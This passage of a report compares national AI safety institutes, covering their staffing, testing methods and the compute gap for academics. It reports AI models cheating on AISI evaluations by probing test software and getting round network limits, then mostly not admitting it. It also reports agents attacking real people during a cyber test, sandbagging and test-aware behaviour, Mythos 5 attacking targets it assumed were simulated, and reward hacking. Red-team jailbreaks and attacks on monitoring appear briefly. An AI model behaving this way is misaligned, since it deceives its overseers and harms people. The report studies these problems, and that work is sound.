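Irving says he left for family reasons, to return to the San Francisco area and start a nonprofit that researches alignment. He remains an adviser to AISI and invited experienced researchers to apply for his job. Gal had left earlier, some time after March 2025. The job of research director had also changed. In early 2024 the three research directors were the most senior people on the research side. When AISI recruited for the role in August 2025, at £105,000 to £145,000, the new director was to run one technical team, or propose a new one, and work with Irving on wider strategy (AI Security Institute's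 *Research Director*).

In June 2026 the government advertised a more powerful post, a chief research officer who would lead AISI jointly with its director. According to the Civil Service, the two would be equals, with the research officer in charge of scientific direction and technical capability, and the director in charge of policy, national security and operations. The AI Security Institute's *Chief Research Officer* advert offered a salary of £230,000 to £240,000, at least £67,500 more than the director's. The government expected the research officer to stay for at least one year and the director for at least three.

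A professor could meet these terms more easily than most people. One year is the length of a long sabbatical, the salary is well above most professors' pay, and the advert required a significant body of original research in frontier AI. But it also required experience of running large technical programmes, which fewer academics have.

Henry de Zoete became director of the AI Security Institute in August and Nate Burnikell became chief strategy officer, while the interim director, Adam Beaumont, returned to GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency (UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026)). Jade Leung stepped down as chief technology officer at the end of September. In October the institute was still inviting expressions of interest from potential research directors. At the end of November its directors were still de Zoete and Burnikell.

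AISI does not appear to have named a chief research officer, six months after advertising for one. Burnikell is probably the closest it has to a head of research. His official biography, *Nate Burnikell*, records that he was previously deputy director of the research unit, where he set research strategy and led the technical teams. He is a career civil servant who joined through a graduate scheme and worked on the pandemic response and on housing Ukrainian refugees. Below him in June, a similar manager, the former McKinsey consultant Konstantin Sietzy, led the unit that covers societal impacts, which is one half of the research organisation (AIDAQ, *Konstantin Sietzy*). De Zoete, an entrepreneur and former government adviser, is a visiting fellow at two Oxford centres (*Henry De Zoete*), but these are honorary ties of the sort that universities offer to officials.

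Summerfield may well still be at AISI. He was research director in June, and the careers page does not list him among those who have left. If he is still there, he is the last of the professors who helped set the institute's direction in its first year. AISI lost its chief scientist and chief technology officer within a few months, which has left generalists at the top of a research organisation, though perhaps only temporarily. Gal's appointment, which people cite as the British model, was more typical of AISI in 2024 than it is now.

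There is some doubt about which department AISI belongs to. UKTN reported in August that the government had scrapped the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but AISI's website still listed the institute there at the end of November. Anyone negotiating a secondment would need to know which department will sign it.

### Canada: paying professors where they are

Canada launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. Its English abbreviation, CAISI, is the same as the American body's, but the two are unrelated. The Canadian institute sits in the federal industry department and divides its research between two organisations. The National Research Council, the government's laboratory organisation, carries out projects that the government chooses. CIFAR, a research charity that has managed Canada's national AI research strategy since 2017, runs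 a programme of projects that academics propose.

CIFAR's programme began with two serving professors as co-directors. Catherine Régis teaches law at the Université de Montréal, and Nicolas Papernot, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, works on the security and privacy of machine learning. They choose among proposals and set priorities while still teaching and running their research groups. No one needs a secondment or a government job, and funded researchers stay at their universities.

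The Canadian government gets good research through CIFAR's programme, including from people who would never move to Ottawa, but it does not get staff. If a developer offered the government an unreleased model, the professors in the programme would not be on hand to test it, and most would not have permission to see it. The National Research Council's half of the programme is the more obvious place for that work.

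### Singapore and South Korea

In May 2024 Singapore designated the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University as its AI Safety Institute. The government had set up the centre two years earlier with S$50 million to research technologies for trustworthy data sharing and AI. Its executive director, Lam Kwok Yan, is a computer science professor at the university. The institute's researchers were university employees from the start, so Singapore did not need to recruit academics into it.

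Regulatory policy stayed with the government, mainly the Infocomm Media Development Authority, which oversees the digital sector. Officials still work closely with professors, who are generally a short drive away in a country with two large research universities and a small civil service. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a report on priorities for AI safety research that followed a conference in May, lists a steering committee that included Luke Ong of Nanyang, Mohan Kankanhalli of the National University of Singapore and Lee Wan Sie of the development authority, along with scientists from China, North America and elsewhere. All the members took part as individuals.

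South Korea opened its AI institute in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a large state-funded laboratory that could provide engineers, offices and an existing payroll. ETRI's researchers are neither ministry civil servants nor university staff. The institute's first director was Kim Myung-joo, a professor of information security at Seoul Women's University who had worked on AI ethics.

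This reverses the usual American pattern, in which the visiting academic does the specialist work and a permanent official runs the office. Kim had more authority over his institute's programme than Gal had over AISI's, because Gal worked under a director from Downing Street. But Kim's institute was a step removed from ministers. The science ministry makes the policy, under a national AI law that took effect in January 2026 and gives the institute a statutory basis.

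### Australia

Australia's institute is newer and more conventional. The government announced it in November 2025 with A$29.9 million in funding, and it opened in 2026 (The Star, *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, 2026). It belongs to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, and its first head, Kate Conroy, is a general manager, the department's title for officials who run its branches. So an academic who wants to help has to become a public servant, at least temporarily, or work under contract.

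In May 2026 Australia's new AI institute signed an agreement with AISI to share information about frontier models and how to test them, which also opened the way to staff exchanges (DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*). For a new institute, someone on loan from AISI may be more useful than a visiting professor, because they would already have tested unreleased models. However, these exchanges move people who already work in government, so they would bring in university researchers only indirectly.

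### The European Union: lent officials and a panel

The European Commission set up an AI Office in 2024 to enforce the parts of the EU's AI Act that apply to general-purpose models. The office can bring in university researchers as staff through a scheme for "seconded national experts", people whom a public employer in a member state lends to the Commission. The employer keeps paying the salary and the Commission adds living allowances. Like an IPA assignment, a secondment can initially last up to two years and can usually be extended to four.

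The scheme is mainly for staff of national ministries and agencies, and the Commission takes people from universities and nonprofit research bodies only by exception. The experts also have less authority than an American assignee. They assist Commission officials and may not represent the Commission on their own or hold management posts, so Summerfield could not have led a team at the AI Office under this scheme.

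Most academics are more likely to deal with the office through its scientific panel, which the AI Act created. In 2025 the Commission called for 60 experts to serve renewable two-year terms while keeping their own jobs. The Act requires them to have up-to-date scientific or technical expertise and to be independent of any company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models. They must publish a declaration of interests, keep what they learn confidential, and take no instructions in their panel work. The independence requirement excludes a professor employed part-time by a frontier developer, but it is less clear whether it excludes one whose students have had fellowships from the same company.

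If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the AI Office a formal warning, called a qualified alert. The alert must include the panel's reasons, and the Commission may then open an investigation. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer. When the Commission decides to evaluate a model, it can appoint panel members to do the evaluation, and the developer must provide access or face a fine. Under the Act, the Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin in August 2026.

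Britain has also had advisers from the beginning, but without such powers. Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal, joined the taskforce's advisory board in 2023 and was still on it in 2026. He also chairs the international scientific report on AI safety, for which AISI provides the support staff.

### Access, authority and speed

Under these designs, the professor works inside the government, at a university that hosts the institute, or at their home university while giving the institute occasional advice.

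| | Professor inside the government | Institute inside a university | Part-time panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models | Same access as permanent staff, subject to vetting | Possible by contract with the developer, but harder to secure | Only for members appointed to a particular evaluation |
| Authority | Can run a team and brief ministers | Sets its own research; a ministry or regulator acts on the results | Can warn or advise; officials decide |
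| Speed | Days, if the person is there most of the week | Days for core staff, months for joint projects | Depends on when members are free and on formal procedure |

The strongest argument for moving professors into government is that it gives them access to restricted models and classified information. In April 2026 AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. A developer that lends such a model wants to know who will see it, where it will be kept and what happens if it leaks. A government institute with vetted staff and its own building can easily meet these concerns. Universities often sign confidentiality agreements with companies, but their buildings are open and their students come and go, so they are poorly suited to keeping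 classified information about biological weapons. Singapore's institute avoided the problem in 2025, when it led a joint exercise on testing models in different languages, by using models that anyone could download.

Working in government does not guarantee access to models, as the interruption in September showed. The Indian Express reported that no organisation outside the United States then had Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 model, and different employment contracts would not have changed that. Irving also thinks that some research is still easiest inside a company, such as work that needs full access to the internals of the most capable models, or reinforcement learning (training by reward) at full scale. Members of the EU's panel normally see nothing confidential, but once the Commission appoints them to an evaluation, their requests for access have legal force. AISI's researchers see more models,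 but their requests have no such legal backing.

Researchers who work inside an institute gain authority by being present when decisions are made. In his first few days at AISI, Irving was asked to work on the wording of the Seoul commitments, the safety promises that AI companies made at the summit of May 2024. Officials were settling the text that month, and he worked nearby. A panel member in Toulouse might have sent excellent comments a week after the text was agreed. A research director can also tell a team to stop one test and start another, which neither a grant holder nor an adviser can do.

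A professor on a government contract who thinks a minister is ignoring a dangerous result can argue in private and eventually resign. Panel members are in a stronger position because they can put a warning on the record if they agree among themselves, and the government doesn't pay their salaries. University-hosted institutes are somewhere in between, because their staff have academic freedom but their budget comes from the government they advise.

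The designs differ most in speed. AISI published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, and its red team, which tries to break models' safeguards, took about six hours to get hacking advice out of a new version of ChatGPT. Full-time staff do this kind of work, and the red team's leader, Xander Davies, is a 25-year-old who joined after studying at Harvard. Researchers could not have fitted a six-day test around their teaching. An AISI joint project takes four to six months, which is quick by academic standards, but a developer may release more than one new model in that time.

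Most research does not have to be finished in six days. A study of how chatbots influence voters, or a better way to measure whether a model's safeguards work, can take a year and still be useful for later models. Canada's design suits this work well, as does having a professor give AISI's researchers half a day a week.

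## Which parts of an AI institute's work do university researchers do well?

University researchers are strongest at measurement problems, such as designing a test, running an experiment on people, or working out how much a noisy result proves. Many are also well prepared for alignment research, which can take years. Their training helps less with getting the best performance out of a newly released model or running dangerous tests securely.

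| Task | What it involves | Subjects that prepare people for it | How far the preparation goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing a valid test | Making sure a score reflects the ability or risk in question | Psychology, education, political science | Deep on principles, thin on how models cheat |
| Elicitation | Drawing out a model's full abilities | Machine learning, software engineering | Good basics, but the craft dates quickly |
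| Trials of harmful help | Measuring how much a model helps people do something dangerous | Medicine, experimental psychology, economics, plus biology or chemistry | Deep on trial design; few people also know the hazard |
| Statistics | Separating real differences from chance | Statistics and most quantitative sciences | Deep, and transfers almost unchanged |
| Testing safeguards | Trying to get past a model's protections | Computer security, machine learning | Deep for a few; much of the skill is outside universities |
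| Judging safety arguments | Checking whether a developer's evidence supports its claim that a model is safe enough | Safety engineering, philosophy, law | Partial, because the methods are unsettled |
| Alignment research | Finding ways to make models pursue their designers' aims | Machine learning, mathematics, cognitive science | Deep, usually in one narrow area |

### Designing a valid test

AI researchers measure models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A benchmark has construct validity if its scores support claims about the thing it is supposed to measure. Psychologists developed formal checks for this because they could not observe traits such as personality directly. AI researchers cannot directly observe "reasoning" or "harmlessness" in a model either.

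Machine-learning researchers often neglect these checks. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford-led review with at least one AISI-affiliated author, 29 experts examined 445 papers that introduced benchmarks at leading conferences. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and more than a quarter relied at least partly on material chosen because it was easy to get. The reviewers agreed only moderately on the 46 papers that two of them read, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but most papers would still lack statistical comparisons even if the true figure were well above 16%.

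The review is good evidence that academics can improve an institute's tests. But university researchers also wrote many of the weak benchmarks, so it matters which academics an institute recruits. Someone who designs school examinations routinely has to defend a test's validity, which even an excellent machine-learning professor may never have had to do.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applied a related idea from 1950s psychology, that two tests of the same thing should rank the people who take them in a similar order. The team, mostly from American universities with some members at Microsoft, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Safety benchmarks meant to measure the same concept often ranked the models quite differently. BBQ, a test of social bias, ranked them more like the reasoning tests than like the other bias tests. Developers often report BBQ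 as their only bias result, so an improved score could mean that a model reasons better, not that it is less biased. An institute needs staff who would notice this in a developer's report.

Test designers also have to expect more cheating than most psychologists have met. AISI tested five leading models 475 times each, and all five cheated, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). Some looked up answers online, worked around network restrictions or probed the testing software. A model that cheats successfully looks more capable than it is, so testers have to check how it reached an answer as well as whether the answer was right. When AISI asked the models about their conduct, they both named what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time.

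### Statistics on small numbers of runs

A model can succeed at a task once and fail on the next attempt, so testers repeat the task. In May 2026 AISI tested a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. The model completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

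The standard 95% intervals for the model's true success rate run from about 31% to 83% on The Last Ones and from about 11% to 60% on Cooling Tower, so ten attempts at each are too few to establish that Cooling Tower is harder for the model. Around 100 attempts would narrow each interval to about ten points either side, but long attempts use a lot of compute, and testers may have only days before a release.

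They are enough, however, to show that the model can complete both attacks, which may be all a minister needs to know. A good statistician can tell officials which of these questions can be answered from the data. Almost anyone with a quantitative PhD can do the basic calculation, and specialists in experimental design can also work out how to divide a limited number of runs between tasks.

### Experiments on people

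Some risks depend on what people can do with a model's help. Researchers can measure this with an uplift trial, in which one group of volunteers gets the model and another gets only ordinary resources such as a search engine. Both groups then attempt a harmless task that requires the same skills as a dangerous one.

In an invented example, 9 of 30 volunteers succeed without the model and 15 of 30 succeed with it. The model seems to raise the success rate by 20 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from about minus 4 to plus 44, so the result is compatible with no effect and with a very large one. With 300 people in each group, the same rates would give an interval of about 12 to 28 points. Medical researchers and economists know these problems well, and they also know that people drop out, ignore instructions or use the treatment badly. The volunteers' skill with the model matters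 too, because a novice who writes poor prompts may get much less help from it than a determined attacker would.

AISI's persuasion experiments also use random assignment, and they are the best published example of what university researchers can do inside an institute. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) tested how well chatbots could change political opinions. Kobi Hackenburg, one of its two lead authors, was a doctoral student at Oxford while working as a research scientist at AISI (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2025, *Oxford and AISI researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions*). The other lead author was at the London School of Economics, and Chris Summerfield, AISI's research director from Oxford, was one of the two senior authors. The British government paid for the research.

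The team recruited 76,977 adults in the UK for three online experiments between December 2024 and May 2025. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 models and then rated it again. The researchers told the model which position to argue for, from a politically balanced set of 707, and randomly assigned it one of eight persuasion strategies. They measured persuasion as the difference in average final opinion between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

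Larger models were more persuasive, but only by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the compute used to train them. Changes developers made after a model's initial training had a larger effect. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that were the same size but had different later training were 3.5 points apart. The researchers also trained a separate model to predict which of a dozen or more possible replies would shift a person's opinion most. When they used it to choose a small open model's replies, the effect rose from about 6 points to 9, at least matching the older version of GPT-4o. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point.

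Telling the model to offer plenty of facts and evidence worked best. It shifted opinions by 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points from simply telling the model to be persuasive.

It also made the models less truthful. The team used a model to check 466,769 claims and compared its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. The model rated 81% of the claims accurate. But when the newer GPT-4o used the facts-and-evidence strategy, 62% of its claims were rated accurate, compared with 78% when it used other strategies. The researchers estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive features would shift opinions by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16%.

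Falsehood itself does not seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told one large model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model making many claims may run out of reliable facts.

The sample is very large, and the team registered its studies in advance. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants still showed 36% to 42% of the original change in opinion. The main weakness is that the participants were paid volunteers, and it is unclear how many people would choose to argue about politics with a chatbot for nine minutes. The link between the amount of information and persuasion is also less certain than the headline suggests, because the correlation across strategies was 0.76 with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.99.

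A follow-up gives the information theory more support. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), again mainly from Oxford and AISI, compared newer models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The humans included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The models still beat the debaters by 4.6 points. Coaching 43 of the debaters on the AI's methods narrowed the gap to about 4 points, and the gap closed when the AI had to write messages as short as the debaters' and at their speed. In a separate experiment, AI raised more than three times as much for Save the Children as professional canvassers did.

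Text chat favours the AI, which can produce 294 words almost at once while a debater needs about a minute and a half to write 54, so the gap between them might be smaller in speech. Even so, an institute of engineers could easily have done this work badly, because it required a custom platform for live conversations, a tournament to find talented amateurs and careful thought about incentives. Experimental social scientists are used to most of this.

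### Elicitation and safeguards

Academic studies often make little effort to elicit a model's best performance. Desai and colleagues gave the models no worked examples and, on tests that a program could mark, told them to reply only in the required format. That is reasonable for comparing rankings, but it can lower the score of a model that does better when it reasons in writing first. To save compute, they also left out tasks that needed more than one exchange, so the study didn't cover agents working on their own for hours. Hackenburg and Tappin's team put much more effort into elicitation, but still said the gain from its method of choosing replies was probably a lower bound, because the method only chose among replies to the same prompt.

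Permanent staff can also fail to draw out a model's full ability. AISI limited models to 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) in the tests it used to track cyber ability over time. The limit made models easier to compare but understated their ability, because recent models do much better with larger budgets. In other experiments AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens. It also revised its estimate of the doubling time for cyber ability from eight months to 4.7. Testers have to notice when an old limit starts to hide progress, and a professor who last ran these tests a year ago could easily miss it.

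Tests can go out of date just as quickly. In April 2026 AISI was using The Last Ones, which simulates a small, weakly defended network. By late 2026 two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had solved AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, in every run they completed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Zero Energy has stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI built these harder ranges itself, in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, so the example doesn't show that academics design tests badly. But an institute that needs a harder test every few months can't schedule that work around university terms.

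The persuasion research stayed useful for longer, even though the newest models in the 2025 study were at least seven months old when it appeared in *Science*. The team mainly studied why chatbots persuade people, and the findings still helped them test later models. In the follow-up, they prompted newer models with the same information strategy. University researchers are probably more valuable to an institute when they study causes like this than when they score the latest release.

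Safeguard testing needs both research and persistence. AISI's red team used to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules, in minutes. With a later generation of models it took several hours, about 40 times as long, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The team could still get past the safeguards of every system it tested. Computer security PhDs teach people to think like attackers, and machine-learning researchers have long studied inputs that fool neural networks, but many of the best attackers learned outside universities. The AI Safety Institute held workshops at DEF CON, a hacker convention, for its first list of open problems in AI security. Its academic partners have worked on slower research, such as unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a model and could leave less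 for a jailbreak to expose.

Running the tests safely is a separate skill. In July 2026, AI agents in an AISI cyber test took sustained action against real people outside the exercise. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations while it restricted internet access, set up monitoring of tests as they ran and reconsidered their design. It resumed most work around the end of September (AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026)). Few university laboratories have had to contain an experiment that might attack somebody, so an institute needs security engineers for this even if it has many professors on loan.

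### Safety arguments and alignment research

A developer may offer a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers already write them for nuclear plants and railways. A safety engineering academic knows how to look for hidden assumptions and single points of failure, and a philosopher or lawyer can often spot a conclusion that doesn't follow from its evidence.

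Nobody yet has a settled way to provide the evidence for AI. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make standardised claims that an outsider could verify or falsify. They report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to game those benchmarks. A nuclear engineer can draw on decades of data about how pumps fail, but someone judging whether a model might undermine human control has nothing comparable. Academic training therefore helps researchers ask better questions more than it helps them find answers. In September 2026 two Oxford researchers, Osborne and Barez, called for better measurement tools in *Flying blind into the AI age*, partly for this reason.

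Alignment research is closer to ordinary university work. A mathematician can spend two years on one way of supervising a model more capable than its supervisor, and the result may apply to models that don't exist yet. This is the main reason AISI's grants to outside teams make sense. Alignment research is harder to do from a university when it depends on a particular recent model. AISI's own staff investigated the July incident by re-creating the original test and watching how Anthropic's Mythos 5 and other models behaved in it. They needed access to those models and to the details of what had gone wrong.

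### Knowing one field and knowing the current models

Professors are experts because they have spent years on a few questions. Summerfield's background in psychology helped AISI study persuasion, but it would have been much less useful for assessing a cyber range.

An institute also needs staff who know roughly what every important model can do, which tools help it and how it tends to fail. Degrees don't teach this, and the knowledge goes out of date within months. AISI had tested more than 30 frontier systems in about two years when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025.

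Academics who experiment mainly on models that anyone can download are using less capable systems than the best closed ones. AISI found that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Universities can pay to use newer commercial models, but they rarely get access to one before its release or with its safeguards switched off.

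Doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers are often more up to date than their supervisors because they run the experiments. A sensible team therefore combines a senior academic who can recognise a badly designed study with younger researchers and permanent engineers who use the latest models every day. Hackenburg's two studies had teams roughly like this. A professor who comes in one day a week can fill the senior role if the institute already has the younger researchers and engineers.

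### When models suspect a test

All of these skills matter more now that models are harder to monitor and often suspect that they are being tested. Developers cannot yet guarantee that their models will behave as intended, so people need to be able to track what the models do. AISI has found in its pre-deployment testing that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2 December 2026). The technical report behind that publication, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

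A model that suspects it is being tested may behave unusually well. Anthropic has warned that a model might also "sandbag", or deliberately underperform, perhaps to improve its chances of release (Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*). However, Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that OpenAI researchers found six models did worse in a safety test than in similar real coding work, by 10 to 37 percentage points, even though the models voiced suspicion of a test in 57% to 84% of test runs and only 5% to 23% of real use.

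The models' interpretation of the test's purpose seems to explain the result. The test measured whether they respected warnings. Runs in which a model correctly inferred this succeeded 61% of the time, compared with only 23% when a model interpreted the test as checking whether it would resist malicious instructions hidden in its input. The test only approximately matched real cases, and six models is a small sample.

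Psychologists have known about this problem in people for decades. Volunteers try to work out what an experiment is about and adjust their behaviour, so researchers use cover stories, ask participants afterwards what they thought was going on, and check results against behaviour outside the laboratory. The OpenAI comparison uses methods similar to the last two, and a psychologist on secondment could probably suggest more.

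Some of those methods work less well on models. Asking models afterwards is unreliable because they often don't admit to cheating. A cover story that worked on one generation may fail on the next, because more capable models are better at spotting inconsistent tool outputs and artificial data. Building a convincing fake environment is largely software engineering, and somebody has to redo it as models improve.

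Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 often decided, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure, even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

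## How much does it matter that they have not trained frontier models?

Most professors who join an AI institute have never helped train a frontier model. This inexperience matters most when someone has to work out why a model misbehaves, draw out its abilities with further training, or decide whether to believe a developer's account of its own research.

### The compute gap

In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024), Besiroglu and colleagues found that teams made up only of academics had become rarer in the research that needs the most compute, especially on large general-purpose models. Academics were increasingly building on models that companies had trained. For *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 researchers about their machines and then timed training runs on similar ones. They were fairly optimistic, finding that an academic with four graphics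 processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, could train a model with a billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, in 18 days.

That was already a small model in 2024, and companies have pulled further ahead since. The 2025 edition of Stanford's AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, credited industry with nearly 90% of the notable models of 2024, up from 60% the year before. The record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Universities often keep a cluster for four or five years, and if the trend held for four, the record would grow more than a hundredfold in that time.

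### Training a large model on a university cluster

Suppose a university wanted to train a model using 10^25 operations, counting each addition or multiplication as one. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than this poses a systemic risk. Since June 2026, Anthropic has also recommended this threshold for regulating large developers' models, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*.

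The calculation below assumes Nvidia H100 chips or close equivalents, each capable of about 10^15 operations a second at the precision normally used for training. It also assumes the job runs at 40% of that speed, has the whole cluster to itself and runs without failures. The time in seconds is 10^25 divided by (number of chips × 10^15 × 0.4).

| Cluster | Useful operations per second | Time for 10^25 operations |
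|---|---|---|
| 8 chips, one research group's server | 3.2 × 10^15 | 99 years |
| 64 chips, a well-equipped department | 2.6 × 10^16 | 12 years |
| 1,000 chips, a large shared university cluster | 4 × 10^17 | 9½ months |
| 5,448 chips, Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer | 2.2 × 10^18 | 53 days |
| 100,000 chips, a company data centre | 4 × 10^19 | 3 days |

All the sizes except Isambard-AI's are illustrative. If 64 chips is typical, a university would need about 12 years to train the model, and its chips would be obsolete long before it finished. It would also get only one attempt. Developers run many smaller experiments before a large training run, and their staff learn most of what they know by seeing which ones fail.

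Frontier models may take less compute than outsiders have assumed. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10^26 operations. He added that public estimates had typically been too high. At 10^26 operations, every time in the table would be ten times longer.

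### Why better algorithms don't close the gap

Kaplan also wrote that algorithmic progress, meaning better ways of using the same compute, had dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. This may favor universities, which have plenty of ideas but few chips. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) offers some support. It catalogued 36 training improvements used in the large models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and found that a team limited to eight H100 chips could have developed about half of them. But among the innovations that needed significant resources, the requirement doubled each year.

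Some ideas look unimpressive until someone tries them on a large model. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses experiments comparing the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, with the older LSTM. In a training run of about 10^15 operations, using the Transformer helped as much as a sixfold increase in compute. The equivalent increase was 28-fold at 10^17 operations, and the researchers extrapolated to about 91-fold at the scale its inventors used when they introduced it in 2017. Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* of a technique that improves efficiency by only 10% at 10^20 operations but fourfold at 10^25. The owner of the eight-chip server could run the smaller test overnight and might reasonably drop the idea after seeing the result.

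Companies also publish few of their best methods, and a university can't buy an unpublished training recipe the way it can, in principle, buy chips. So if Kaplan is right about algorithms, professors need less hardware than they thought to understand frontier training, but more of what they need to know is secret. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, partly because researchers need it to find better algorithms.

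### What people learn by training large models

Some of this knowledge is about breakdowns. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 chips, or nearly eight a day. At the same rate per chip, an eight-chip server would stop about once every nine months. Staff on large runs learn to tell a faulty chip from a mistake in the code, and when to go back to a saved copy of the model. An institute rarely needs these skills because the models it receives are already trained.

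Data matter more to a tester. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using public datasets and methods from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better model designs and training methods. Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, which the eight-chip server could do in under an hour, so a university could easily repeat the research. But this would not reveal what a company put in its own dataset. A tester who wants to know whether a model learned about a pathogen from its training data, or whether that data included the answers to a benchmark, has to ask the company.

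The biggest gap in academic experience is probably in reinforcement learning. Developers first pretrain a model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to reward it for completing tasks such as writing working code. This second stage can improve a model a lot even when pretraining has hardly changed. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports figures that Kaplan published on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, but o1 scored 142.5 on a combined index of benchmarks and GPT-4o scored 127. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, and scored 137.

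Doing this at scale takes thousands of simulated tasks, software to run them in parallel and automatic graders that a model can't easily fool. Kaplan warns that flawed reward environments can directly teach an agent to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. Someone who has built such environments would have a good idea where to look when a model cheats on a test. A professor who has only read about this behaviour, usually called reward hacking, might suspect the same cause but wouldn't know which kinds of grader tend to produce it.

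Companies also have their own safety practices, such as systems that monitor the AI agents their staff use. Outsiders know little about how these work day to day, including which alerts get ignored. They can learn this quickly once a company lets them in, even if they have never trained a model. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, sent a staff member to attack part of Anthropic's monitoring for three weeks and published the results in March 2026. A similar exercise at OpenAI, with a second tester from the nonprofit Redwood Research, followed in October. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities.

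### Does a tester need this experience?

The case that testers need training experience depends mostly on elicitation. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, describes AI development as pretraining a model, then using prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning to elicit the abilities it already has. On this view, a developer's later training and an institute's elicitation are the same kind of work. An institute that only writes prompts could badly underestimate how capable a stolen model would become if a hostile government trained it further. To measure that, it needs staff who can run reinforcement learning well, though Geoffrey Irving thinks full-scale work is still easiest inside a company.

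Pachocki's article also gives a reason to think that a lack of training experience matters less. OpenAI's models have improved steadily at predicting text since GPT-3.5, but Pachocki stresses that it was not clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which level. The people who train frontier models also have to test them to find out what they can do. If training experience doesn't let them predict a model's abilities, a tester without it is at less of a disadvantage than it might seem.

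Much of the difficulty in testing models has little to do with training them. METR estimated in early 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete software tasks that take a human programmer 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so too few unsolved tasks remained to establish an upper limit. Writing the harder tasks METR needed takes experienced programmers and people who understand measurement.

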